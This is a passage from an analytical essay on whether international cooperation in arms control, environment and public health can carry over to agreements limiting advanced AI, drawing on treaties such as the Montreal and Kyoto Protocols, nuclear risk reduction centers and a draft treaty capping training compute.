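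Musto finds that later arms control initiatives took broad inspiration from Antarctica, but that regional differences limited what they could adapt. Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, based on the same research, doubts that the model would work in the Arctic and recommends following its spirit there. The Arctic has inhabitants, oil, shipping routes and Russian missile submarines. AI resembles the Arctic more than the Moon in 1967, since companies and armed forces have already invested heavily in it. Eisenhower's point about vested interests therefore works against an AI agreement.

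### An office that took on new subjects

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a good test of whether an existing channel can carry something new. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace them to a working group led by US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who wanted Washington and Moscow to keep a round-the-clock watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Several close calls in 1983 strengthened the senators' case, including one in which a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she knows the centers well but is also inclined to view them favorably.

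On 15 September 1987, the two governments agreed to set up the centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Nunn and Warner had hoped that the centers would also host discussions of nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. Instead, the centers provided a secure line for sending the notices that other agreements required. According to CIA reports from the negotiations, the Americans suggested wider uses, such as notices of military exercises, but the Soviet side insisted on covering only nuclear matters.

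Even at the start, the centers mostly carried messages required by earlier agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol I to the Agreement* lists notices of missile launches under a 1971 agreement first. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, that agreement and others like it covered only some launches. In 1988 the two sides agreed to give notice of all launches of long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles at least 24 hours in advance, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact.

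The Americans and Soviets agreed on this very fast. According to the Reagan Library (1988), the Americans handed over a draft in Geneva, the Soviets replied on a Sunday with one "very similar" to it, and ministers signed the final text two days later, on 31 May. The negotiators had earlier rules to extend and an office ready to deliver the messages, so the speed fits the argument about saved time. But they were also preparing for a summit in Moscow, and summits make negotiators hurry whether or not they have earlier texts to copy.

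The centers then took on many subjects besides missiles. By 1997 the American center was handling notices on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons. In 2013 the United States and Russia began to use the line for cyber incidents, so that either government could quickly ask about an attack it believed was coming from the other's territory. By 2023 the American center was exchanging messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 treaties and agreements. New START alone had generated over 25,000 notifications.

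The United States shares information about cyberattacks with the other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a security body that includes Russia. It first used that system in 2020 to report on the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers got into American government networks. Washington later blamed Russian intelligence. The channel gave governments a place to raise the matter but did nothing to prevent the attack. Arguably, a channel can do no more than that, so people who want a hotline for AI incidents should not expect it to produce restraint.

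Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit that there is little public evidence that the centers prevented anything in their original nuclear role, and they rely on comparing two episodes. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert, and an official used the center to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. In 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket by another route, and the notice never reached the crews who ran the early-warning radars. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether they were under attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the center would have reached the crews. They are probably right, but the evidence is thin because it consists of one actual success and one hypothetical one.

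A warning about AI sent through an existing channel could fail as the 1995 warning did. Norway sent that warning, but the failure occurred inside the Russian government. The centers are useful for missiles because they connect to the people who watch for missiles. An office in a foreign or defence ministry might have no such connection to the companies that run the most capable AI systems, in which case the warning would not reach them.

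The best evidence that a channel can work without trust comes from the period after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other contacts between the two governments became sparse, but the line stayed open, and staff kept contacting their counterparts every two hours to test it. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) ranks advance notice of launches among the most important tools for reducing nuclear risk, even though it describes the outlook for arms control as poor.

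None of this gives the United States a similar line to China. Russia and three Central Asian states made border agreements with China in 1996 and 1997, and Russia has used its own center for notices under them, so Beijing is familiar with exchanging military data. Gottemoeller and Zhukov could not establish whether China has a comparable office. They suggest the centers as a model for communication among the five recognised nuclear powers, which would mean copying the design because there is no such channel to extend. When Washington and Beijing added AI to an existing channel, they used the one for trade.

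### Framework conventions

Some negotiators copy a procedure for reaching agreement and leave the contents open. In a framework convention, governments first sign a general treaty that states an aim, establishes regular meetings and a secretariat, and provides a way to add further commitments. They negotiate binding limits later, usually in separate treaties called protocols. This approach suits problems that governments take seriously before they know what to do about them.

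Later negotiators had the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in mind as their model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that its signatories were not sure enough of the science to commit to specific measures, so they committed to research. The convention imposed no binding restrictions on the chemicals that damage ozone.

Climate negotiators adopted the ozone treaty's arrangement in 1992, with a yearly conference of the parties, a body for scientific advice and a procedure for adding protocols. Individual clauses carried over too. Finke notes that the withdrawal article of the Vienna Convention on ozone has the same structure as that of the Paris Agreement, adopted thirty years later. Under both, a country must wait several years after the treaty takes effect and then give a year's notice. The United States has used the Paris clause twice,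 while no country has used the ozone one.

The same treaty design produced very different results for ozone and climate. Governments added binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals within two years, in the Montreal Protocol, but their first binding climate targets took five years, and the United States never ratified them. Because the two conventions were so similar in design, most of the difference must have other causes.

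WHO's member states applied the framework convention model to health in 2003, when they adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. More than 180 parties have joined, but the United States signed and never ratified. The drafters kept the name, the conference of the parties and the option of protocols, but they put specific duties in the convention itself, such as health warnings that cover at least 30% of the main faces of a packet within three years. Its only protocol so far, on smuggling, took until 2012 to adopt and until 2018 to come into force. Many countries now have the warnings and advertising bans that the convention calls for, although researchers disagree about how much of the fall in smoking is due to the treaty. The version that worked best in health was therefore one that relied less on adding details later.

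The Pandemic Agreement, with its unfinished annex on sharing pathogens, is a more recent warning about that step. Governments can adopt a text by leaving the hard part for later, but by the time they return to it, those who wanted the easy part may have lost their leverage over everyone else.

### What AI governance has already borrowed

The UN's scientific panel on AI is the most visible example of a borrowed design. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and produce a summary report each year. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is almost exactly how the IPCC describes its own work on climate.

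The panel has the same role as the IPCC, but its designers changed two important things. First, it reports every year. A full round of IPCC reports takes between five and seven years, which would be too slow for AI, where a finding can be out of date within months. Second, the panel's report is written by 40 individuals, while the IPCC's members are governments, whose delegates approve the summaries line by line. That approval is slow and sometimes weakens the text, but it gives the IPCC much of its authority, because a government can't easily disown a summary that its own delegates accepted. Governments do not have the same stake in the panel's report.

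It also lacks the IPCC's starting point. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), an essay on what AI summits can learn from climate diplomacy, describes an earlier assessment of the same kind, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Some of the report's 96 experts expected society-wide harm within a few years, while others thought such risks were decades away. A panel can report such a disagreement accurately, but it can't give governments the common baseline that climate scientists eventually provided.

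A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, borrows much more from earlier agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. It measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. After each article, it lists earlier agreements that did something similar.

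| What the draft requires | Precedents that Scher and colleagues give | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| No party develops superintelligence or allows others to do so on its territory | The Non-Proliferation Treaty; the ban on blinding laser weapons | The nuclear treaty left five countries with their weapons |
| The United States and China each check compliance for themselves | The 1987 missile treaty and the START treaties | Those treaties covered weapons that governments owned, and companies own most AI chips |
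| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests (1974); limits on warships (1922) and warheads (1991) | Instruments abroad can estimate the size of an explosion, but not of a training run |
| Owners move all large groups of AI chips to declared, monitored sites | Ship inventories (1922); START site data; declared chemical weapons plants | Chips are small, and civilian businesses use them every day |

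Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to a treaty between states. Taiwan is also not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. This would solve a problem that could otherwise hold up a negotiation for years, and it requires no goodwill between Beijing and Taipei.

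They write that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective." Even the claim about feasibility is somewhat too strong. Governments have accepted each measure on the list at some time, in some field, but no government has accepted all of them together, and a country that could tolerate any one of them might well refuse the whole set.

The numerical limits also fit badly with Schelling's advice that the strongest limits are a matter of kind, not degree. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and they are right that arms control uses many numbers. But they also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold ability constant, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have to fall to about 4 × 10²² in three years. They propose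 restricting research as well, but there is less precedent for that.

Finke asks how an agreement of this sort should end, but there are almost no precedents to draw on. None of the nine agreements he examines, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, specifies conditions under which the danger has passed and the restrictions should lapse. Their exit provisions mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

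He then judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: does the condition track whether AI has really become safe enough?
2. Sovereignty: can a government still get out if its assessment changes?
3. Verifiability: can everyone tell whether the condition has been met?
4. Precedent: has something like it worked in an earlier agreement?

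Precedent and accuracy often conflict. A fixed time limit scores high on precedent but low on accuracy, because a date doesn't measure safety. The opposite is true of progress in safety research and in society's readiness. The ranking is one researcher's judgement, and it assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared it less, Finke thinks, precedent and sovereignty would count for more. Familiar designs may therefore help most with modest agreements among governments that are only mildly worried.

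Finke borrows from the Vienna Convention but reverses its order. The ozone negotiators agreed on research first and restrictions later. He would start restrictions at once, because AI moves so much faster than ozone depletion, and give a new organisation five years to propose the conditions for lifting them. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a very large data centre so far took about that long. He took the idea of a notice period from older treaties and based its length on the technology, which seems the right way to use a precedent.

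### Whether the analogies mislead

Many critics think that comparisons with nuclear weapons do more harm than good. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sets out the objections to them. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that software is harder to detect than uranium. They also argue that private companies lead the development of AI, that the technology changes faster than institutions can, and that no event has given governments a common view of AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

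These differences matter most for the idea of an "IAEA for AI", which most of the analyses that Hatz reviews treat with caution. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even for nuclear material. Some researchers would therefore control advanced chips instead of software, because chips are physical objects with few manufacturers. But the comparison with uranium is still imperfect, since chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. Controlling chips also can't recall a trained model once somebody has published it.

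In their study of early nuclear diplomacy, Zaidi and Dafoe describe a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that seems more serious than most. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, so it can accept a limit, and even some cheating by the other side, without much danger. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. If there is none, countries would be more tempted to cheat on an AI limit copied from arms control than on the original, and the limit would need better verification to survive.

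Research by Jeffrey Ding, discussed by Hatz, suggests that rivals do need trust to share some tools. Ding studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that simple safety measures were easier to pass on, while complex ones required close technical work, which risked exposing each side's secrets and so required a high degree of trust. The same probably applies to AI. A rival can copy an inspection clause without trusting anyone, but carrying out the inspections requires letting foreign experts into data centres.

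Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. It can also show what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. The lesson for AI is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Scher and colleagues' draft is consistent with this lesson as far as China is concerned, since it gives China the same veto as the United States.

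This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it is weaker support for the claim that cooperation elsewhere makes an AI agreement more likely. Hatz selected works written to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it is unsurprising that they contain some. And if failures are as instructive as successes, negotiators can learn from treaties that already exist or that collapsed long ago. A new agreement on health or climate would add to those lessons only if it included something untried.

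Lessons from past failures can also conflict, as Perlo's essay shows. Perlo wants AI summits to do better than the yearly UN climate conferences, which took 21 meetings to reach the Paris Agreement, whose targets are not binding. He argues that governments should start serious talks on binding AI rules now, before scientists agree on the risks, and have a text ready for when the danger becomes obvious. But he also blames the Kyoto negotiators for paying too little attention to what American politicians would ratify. Following the first lesson means pursuing binding rules quickly, while following the second means waiting until the politics allow them. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration. Perlo acknowledges that the comparison with climate has limits, because a few countries control the most advanced AI and treat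 it as a matter of national security, whereas every large economy produces greenhouse gases. That difference could make an AI agreement easier, since fewer governments have to accept it, or harder, since each of them has more to lose.

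## The view that each agreement rests on interests in its own field

Sceptics about spillover point out that a clause borrowed from another treaty or an old hotline only helps two governments that already want to deal with each other. They think a government signs a climate treaty when it expects to gain more than it loses, and would sign an AI agreement for the same reason. Hoffmann thought that cooperation stops spreading when it reaches security, but these sceptics doubt that it spreads much at all.

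Sceptics can admit that earlier treaties give diplomats practice and some useful wording. But these don't change what Washington or Beijing would gain or lose by limiting AI, and the sceptics think gains and losses decide nearly everything.

### Why agreements come in runs

Agreements between rivals tend to come close together, as the hotline, the test ban and the UN call to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit did in 1963. Fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis could have produced all three, even if none of them helped bring about the next.

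A made-up example shows how misleading such a run can be. Suppose that relations between two rivals are good in 100 years and bad in another 100. In a good year they have a 60% chance of signing a climate agreement and, separately, a 60% chance of signing an AI agreement. In a bad year each chance is 10%. Neither agreement has any effect on the other. On average, this is what happens:

| | AI agreements in good years | AI agreements in bad years | AI agreements in all years |
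|---|---|---|---|
| Years with a climate agreement | 36 of 60 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 37 of 70 (53%) |
| Years without one | 24 of 40 (60%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 33 of 130 (25%) |

Good relations make both climate cooperation and an AI agreement more likely. Someone who looked only at the last column would therefore conclude that climate cooperation doubles the chance of an AI agreement, even though it has no effect.

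The standard remedy is to compare only periods in which relations were about equally good, as the two middle columns do. But this comparison would miss a real effect if a climate agreement improved relations and the better relations then led to an AI agreement. So a researcher who ignores relations will probably overstate spillover, and one who adjusts for them may understate it. Relations are also hard to measure, because signing agreements is one of the main signs that two governments are getting on.

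### A state can have several reputations

George Downs, a political scientist, and Michael Jones, a mathematician, argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that all but the newest states have several reputations, each for a different kind of agreement. They disagree with the traditional view among scholars, which is that a state has a single reputation for keeping agreements and everyone it deals with relies on it. On the traditional view, if both governments kept the climate agreement for years, this should help with AI.

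They begin by noting that the same state often has very different records under different treaties. When they wrote, the United States paid its bills to NATO but was behind on its UN dues. Officials at each organisation knew about the other record but planned around the one that affected them.

Their explanation is that the cost of keeping an agreement goes up and down, with recessions and elections for instance, and that a state breaks the agreement when the cost exceeds the benefit. Take two treaties that are exposed to the same costs, one worth 10 to a state and the other worth 4. If the cost rises to 6, the state breaks the smaller treaty and keeps the larger. If it rises to 12, the state breaks both. Its partners in the larger treaty therefore have no reason to panic when it breaks the smaller one, though the reverse doesn't hold. In general, a broken promise should lower other governments'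 expectations only for agreements that meet two conditions:

- the same or similar changes in cost affect them;
- the state values them no more than the agreement it broke.

Downs and Jones compare this to hiring a teenager who turns out to be bad at building a website. If he is new to the neighbourhood, you may also decide not to let him look after your house, but if you have known him since he was a child, you only decide not to let him teach your daughter to program.

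Governments do punish misconduct in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another, which looks like a counterexample. Downs and Jones argue that such sanctions are usually coercion and have little to do with reputation. A government that doubted a partner's reliability would pull back where it was most exposed itself, but governments that impose sanctions pull back where it will hurt the other side most. For example, the United States threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization over human rights, but made no such threat about environmental or arms agreements.

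The theory makes some fields much more relevant to AI than others. Downs and Jones expect a state's conduct in trade and security to affect its reputation most widely, because recessions and wars disrupt many kinds of agreement. They expect conduct under environmental treaties to count for little elsewhere. A military crisis would tempt a government to break limits on both AI and missiles, so its record on missiles is some guide to how it would treat an AI agreement. It is hard to think of a shock that would put similar pressure on both an AI limit and a vaccine-sharing scheme.

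The theory is about broken promises, but the same reasoning applies to kept ones. A state that keeps a minor agreement after it has become hard to keep will probably keep a major one under the same pressure. But keeping an agreement that was always easy to keep, such as a duty to report emissions, gives other states almost no evidence about how a state would behave under an AI treaty.

Downs and Jones illustrate their theory but don't really test it. They also admit that it requires a lot of information, since governments have to keep a separate record for each kind of agreement and judge how similar the agreements are. Busy officials may well form one general opinion of "the Chinese" or "the Americans" instead. The United States and China are old states with long records, but neither has a record of keeping limits on AI, so each will have to judge the other by its record in whatever field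 seems closest. This leaves some room for a reputation to carry over, mostly from arms control.

### Montreal and Kyoto

One way to address the common-cause problem is to compare agreements on different subjects among the same governments. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on the climate, are about the closest historical example. Both added binding limits to a framework convention and dealt with long-lived gases that no country could control alone. Many of the same states took part, and by 1997 they had cooperated successfully on ozone for ten years. If success carried over by itself, Kyoto should have been the easier of the two.

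The Kyoto Protocol went much worse than the Montreal Protocol. Nearly every country joined Montreal and complied with it, and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95%. The United States, then the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, stayed out of Kyoto. Canada joined, but by 2006 its emissions were 28% above its target and its government had given up on meeting it.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that most of the difference comes down to what the United States expected to gain. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, sets out these estimates of the costs and benefits to the United States:

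| | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net result | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net result if the United States acted alone | +1,352 | −325 |

The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as reported in a book by the economist Scott Barrett. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with them. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who estimated that the protocol would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it did not limit emissions from China and India.

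On the figures in the last row, the United States would have come out well ahead by cutting its own use of the chemicals even if every other country had cheated. It still wanted the others to join because their participation nearly tripled the benefits, but it did not have to trust them to act. The most successful environmental treaty is therefore weak evidence that governments can learn to trust each other.

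The two columns are not strictly comparable, and not only because their base years differ. Cost-benefit analyses reduce the value of future benefits by a discount rate. The EPA used a fairly low rate for Montreal, which favours a treaty whose benefits arrive over 180 years. Sunstein accepts that a lower rate could dramatically raise the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. The cost of Kyoto was also very uncertain. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates for the United States ran from $91 billion, if all countries could trade emission permits, to $852 billion if none could. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, argued that the total benefits of Kyoto's cuts should exceed the costs if governments made them in the cheapest way. Sunstein's argument can still hold despite most of these problems, because it requires only that American politicians at the time saw Montreal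 as a bargain and Kyoto as a bad deal.

The way governments changed sides is better evidence than the figures. In the 1980s the United States pushed for deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1978 it had banned most aerosols that used them, so its companies had less to lose and had begun to look for substitutes. Britain, home to the large producer Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted, and European leaders accused the Americans of scaremongering.

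Within ten years of the ozone talks, Europe and the United States had switched roles, with Europe leading on climate and the United States holding back. Germany promised to cut emissions 8% below their 1990 level, but the collapse of the East German economy after reunification had already reduced them by 10%. Russia promised to stay at its 1990 level when it was already 30% below it. The switch is easier to explain by what each government expected emissions cuts to cost than by a habit of cooperation learned in the ozone talks or a natural tendency to cooperate or not.

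Daniel Magraw, a US government official from 1992 to 2001 who later ran an environmental law organisation, disputes the American part of this account. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Magraw (2008) writes that no generally accepted cost-benefit analysis had much influence on American policy towards Kyoto, and that the uncertainties about climate were too large for such an analysis to be meaningful. He blames domestic politics: a Congress hostile to regulation, bitter partisanship, and a Bush administration with close ties to the oil industry and a dislike of binding international law. The title comes from President Bush's reported answer when one of Magraw's staff asked why he would not sign.

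Magraw is probably right that few senators studied the cost-benefit estimates. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would harm the economy or exempt developing countries. One party's ties to oil do not easily explain that vote, since no Democrat dissented. The influence of such estimates is easier to trace for Montreal. Reagan administration officials were split until a study by the President's economic advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

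But Magraw also points out that from the mid-1990s the Senate was reluctant to approve environmental treaties in general. It would not approve the Law of the Sea convention, even though the military, industry, environmental groups and two presidents of different parties all supported it. This counts against the view that interests in a field decide everything, but it does little to support the case for spillover. A Senate that dislikes treaties is another common cause, which makes agreements on climate, the oceans and AI all less likely, however well cooperation in any one of them is going.

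Barrett raises a different difficulty for the sceptics. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), he grants that ozone was the easier problem but says that success was not inevitable and that treaty design made a huge difference. These are some of the contrasts he draws:

- **Trade:** Montreal bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The threat was believable enough that nobody has had to carry it out. Kyoto has nothing similar.
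- **Money:** Under Montreal, rich countries pay the extra costs that poorer ones incur by complying, and by 2009 they had paid over $2.5 billion. Kyoto offered much less, project by project.
- **Coverage:** Montreal requires every country to make cuts eventually, with a later start for poorer ones.
- **Duration:** Montreal's limits are permanent, so companies had a reason to invest in alternatives. Kyoto's targets covered five years.
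- **Substitutes:** The companies that made the harmful chemicals were also the best placed to make and sell the replacements.

Negotiators chose all but the last of these. They changed what countries stood to gain by paying some of them and making it costly for any to stay outside. Interests in a field are therefore not completely fixed before talks begin, and a well-designed agreement can be worthwhile for a government that would otherwise refuse.

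However, Kyoto's negotiators knew about this design and didn't use its most effective parts. Barrett explains that doing so would have been difficult because, while governments can stop shipments of a banned chemical, two identical products from the same country may have emitted very different amounts of carbon in production. AI chips are more like the chemicals, since governments already restrict exports of advanced chips. So Montreal's trade provisions may suit AI better than they suited climate, for reasons unrelated to whether ozone diplomacy built any trust.

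Sunstein himself says that two treaties are a very small sample. Sandler (2017), in *Environmental cooperation*, compares a second pair of similar treaties, two European agreements on air pollution, and finds that the one on sulphur did better than the one on nitrogen oxides. Four treaties are still not many, but the subject mattered in both comparisons.

### What became of US–China health cooperation

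The United States and China needed little trust in each other to cooperate under the Montreal Protocol. They needed more to cooperate on public health, and that cooperation lasted long enough to show how trust changes over time.

SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002. Bouey (2020) testified to a US congressional commission that it infected more than 8,000 people in 26 countries and killed 774 before it disappeared in mid-2003. China fired or penalised over 1,000 officials for their slack response and spent $850 million restructuring its national disease control agency. It also sought closer ties with the United States.

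The Americans were keen as well, although they had only 75 cases and no deaths. Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary, visited China in October 2003, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) opened an office in Beijing the same year. Thompson's department and the Chinese health ministry later trained thousands of public health staff and built a surveillance network of hundreds of laboratories and hospitals, according to the South China Morning Post's *US increasingly excludes China from coronavirus research projects*. Eco-Business' *Broken China-US relations put the world's health at risk* reports that American experts also helped turn China's disease control agency from a research institute into an agency that could respond to outbreaks.

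The start of US-Chinese cooperation on disease outbreaks fits the sceptics' view quite well. Chinese officials had concealed the extent of SARS in early 2003, so Americans had little reason to trust their reports. Cooperation grew quickly anyway, because both governments wanted to catch the next outbreak early.

By the end of 2019, much of the US health and science presence in China had gone. Jacquez (2020), reporting for Reuters, found that the Trump administration had cut the CDC's staff there from 47 to about 14. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* also reports that the National Science Foundation and the US aid agency had closed their Beijing offices, and that the Department of Agriculture had moved out the manager of an animal disease monitoring programme. In an interview for Brandeis University's *How could better US-China relations help fight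 pandemics?*, a health researcher blames budget cuts and growing suspicion of Chinese scientists in the United States.

When the next outbreak came, the heads of the two countries' disease control agencies spoke by telephone in January 2020, and the United States offered to send experts to Wuhan. Despite seventeen years of joint work, China allowed very little access. It did not let any of the experts in until mid-February, when two Americans joined a WHO mission. That spring the US National Institutes of Health stopped funding a joint coronavirus project, and the two governments began to blame each other for the pandemic.

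One reading is that trust doesn't last. The other, which has a good deal in its favor, is that it could have lasted, but the United States cut back the cooperation shortly before it was needed. A program that has lost two-thirds of its staff can't be expected to perform well, and the former officials who spoke to Reuters thought the missing experts might have helped China respond earlier.

But 47 people probably would not have changed much. The main obstacle in January 2020 was that Chinese authorities were slow to release what they knew and controlled where foreign staff could go. American experts in Beijing could have noticed more and passed it on sooner, which might have been valuable, but they could not have entered hospitals in Wuhan without permission.

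The decline also began before Trump. *The Rise and Fall of the US-China Health Relationship* describes how the American presence in China changed during the Obama years, as China's own expertise in epidemics grew. China needed less training, which weakened one of the original reasons for the arrangement. In *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, Seligsohn wants the United States to fully restaff its health offices in China, but on the understanding that the two countries are now peers. A partnership of equals would need a purpose other than training, such as joint use of data.

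The two readings are closer than they look. If hostile relations led Washington to cut the programme and Beijing to keep foreign experts out, then health cooperation depended on the wider relationship and could not sustain it. Trust of this kind seems to need constant funding and a continuing reason to fund it. This is discouraging for AI, because the trust from SARS cooperation mostly did not survive even within health, between agencies that knew each other well, and carrying over to another field is harder. Officials who hope that a health programme will help with AI in ten years would have to keep it going until then, and it would still have to affect decisions made by entirely different people.

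### Agreements that follow disasters

SARS led to cooperation that years of warnings about new diseases had not produced. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House (2026) argue that durable international regimes rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a failure that governments can't ignore. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and tightened rules on bank capital. They expect binding AI governance to remain close to impossible until an AI crisis changes the politics.

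This is compatible with the view that states make agreements based on their interests. A disaster changes what each side expects to gain or lose from an agreement much faster than goodwill does, and it does so for both sides at about the same time.

The historical claim is somewhat overstated. Anyone who starts with a successful regime and looks back for a crisis will usually find one, while plenty of crises lead to nothing. The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty did not follow disasters in Antarctica or in orbit, and governments signed the Vienna Convention on ozone two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. (The binding limits did come after it.)

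Wilkinson and colleagues accept most of the counterargument from people who favour building channels in advance. They write that crises speed up the use of existing institutions and procedures but rarely create them from scratch. The Financial Stability Board, for example, replaced an existing forum. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase down a group of greenhouse gases under the Montreal Protocol, using an American-led draft that had been ready for years. In contrast, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries but led to very little international governance, because no international body had the authority or a plan to deal with it.

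The two nuclear accident conventions of 1986 are a good test of this reply. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The members of the IAEA had adopted both conventions by 26 September, which is exceptionally fast for treaties. One obliges states to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and the other covers emergency assistance.

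After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, IAEA experts wrote voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which the agency published in 1984 and 1985. The negotiators of 1986 could start from these guidelines and work through an organisation to which both superpowers already belonged, which supports the reply on this point.

Still, the guidelines had existed for more than a year without governments turning them into a treaty. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were accidents in the same industry, under the same international agency, but Three Mile Island led only to voluntary guidance. An important difference is that very little radiation escaped from Three Mile Island, while fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe. Preparation allowed governments to move so fast in 1986, but they were willing to act only because Chernobyl had done serious harm across borders.

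Better relations between the superpowers may also have helped. Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for a year and wanted to improve relations with the West, and in May 1986 he publicly called for an international early warning system. The common-cause problem therefore applies here too. Chernobyl might have led to much less cooperation if it had happened in 1983, when the superpowers were barely speaking.

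Crises don't reliably lead to lasting cooperation. COVID-19 was far deadlier than Chernobyl, and WHO already had legally binding rules on reporting outbreaks, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that the pandemic led to little or no lasting international machinery. They conclude that agreement is most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers equally. Chernobyl didn't, since it did enormous damage to the Soviet Union and almost none to the United States. It differed from COVID-19 in that nobody could seriously dispute where the radiation had come from. The AI incidents of 2026 did far less harm than either, but if a worse one occurs, a clear and early account of its cause may matter more for reaching agreement than whether every country suffers equally.

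Specialists in nuclear accidents drafted the guidelines that proved so useful in 1986. The equivalent for AI would be a draft agreement on reporting AI accidents, with a list of officials to call. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing such texts and back-channels in advance. Even with this preparation, a crisis may lead first to modest duties. The 1986 convention lets governments decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and a binding convention on reactor safety did not follow until 1994.

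## Whether good conduct in one field makes a state trusted in another

A government that badly wants limits on AI still has to judge whether its rival would keep them. A disaster can change what both sides want within weeks, but neither learns from it whether the other will cheat. Cooperation in other fields might help them judge this, if a state's behavior over missiles, rivers or vaccines helps predict its behavior over AI.

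### Trust as an estimate

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines a government's trust in another state as the probability it assigns to that state being trustworthy, which it revises as it watches the state act. A state is trustworthy in his model if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than take advantage of it. Each government knows whether its own state is trustworthy but can only guess about the other. Two trustworthy states may therefore arm against each other because each wrongly fears the other, a problem known as the security dilemma.

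Promises do little to build trust, because trustworthy and untrustworthy states would both make them. A costly signal, meaning an act that an untrustworthy state would be unlikely to perform, helps more. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. They usually should be, because although both kinds lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other side cheats, an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up what it could have gained by cheating, which a trustworthy state doesn't want.

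Whether early cooperation shows that a state can be trusted depends on how much is at stake. Suppose two states deal with each other twice, the second time over something important. If very little is at stake the first time, an untrustworthy state will cooperate too, so that it can cheat later when it has more to gain. If too much is at stake, even a trustworthy state won't take the risk. Between these extremes, trustworthy states cooperate and untrustworthy ones don't, so the first step reveals which kind a state is. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, note that Kydd later held that this middle range always exists, however mistrustful the two states are. More mistrustful states need a smaller first step.

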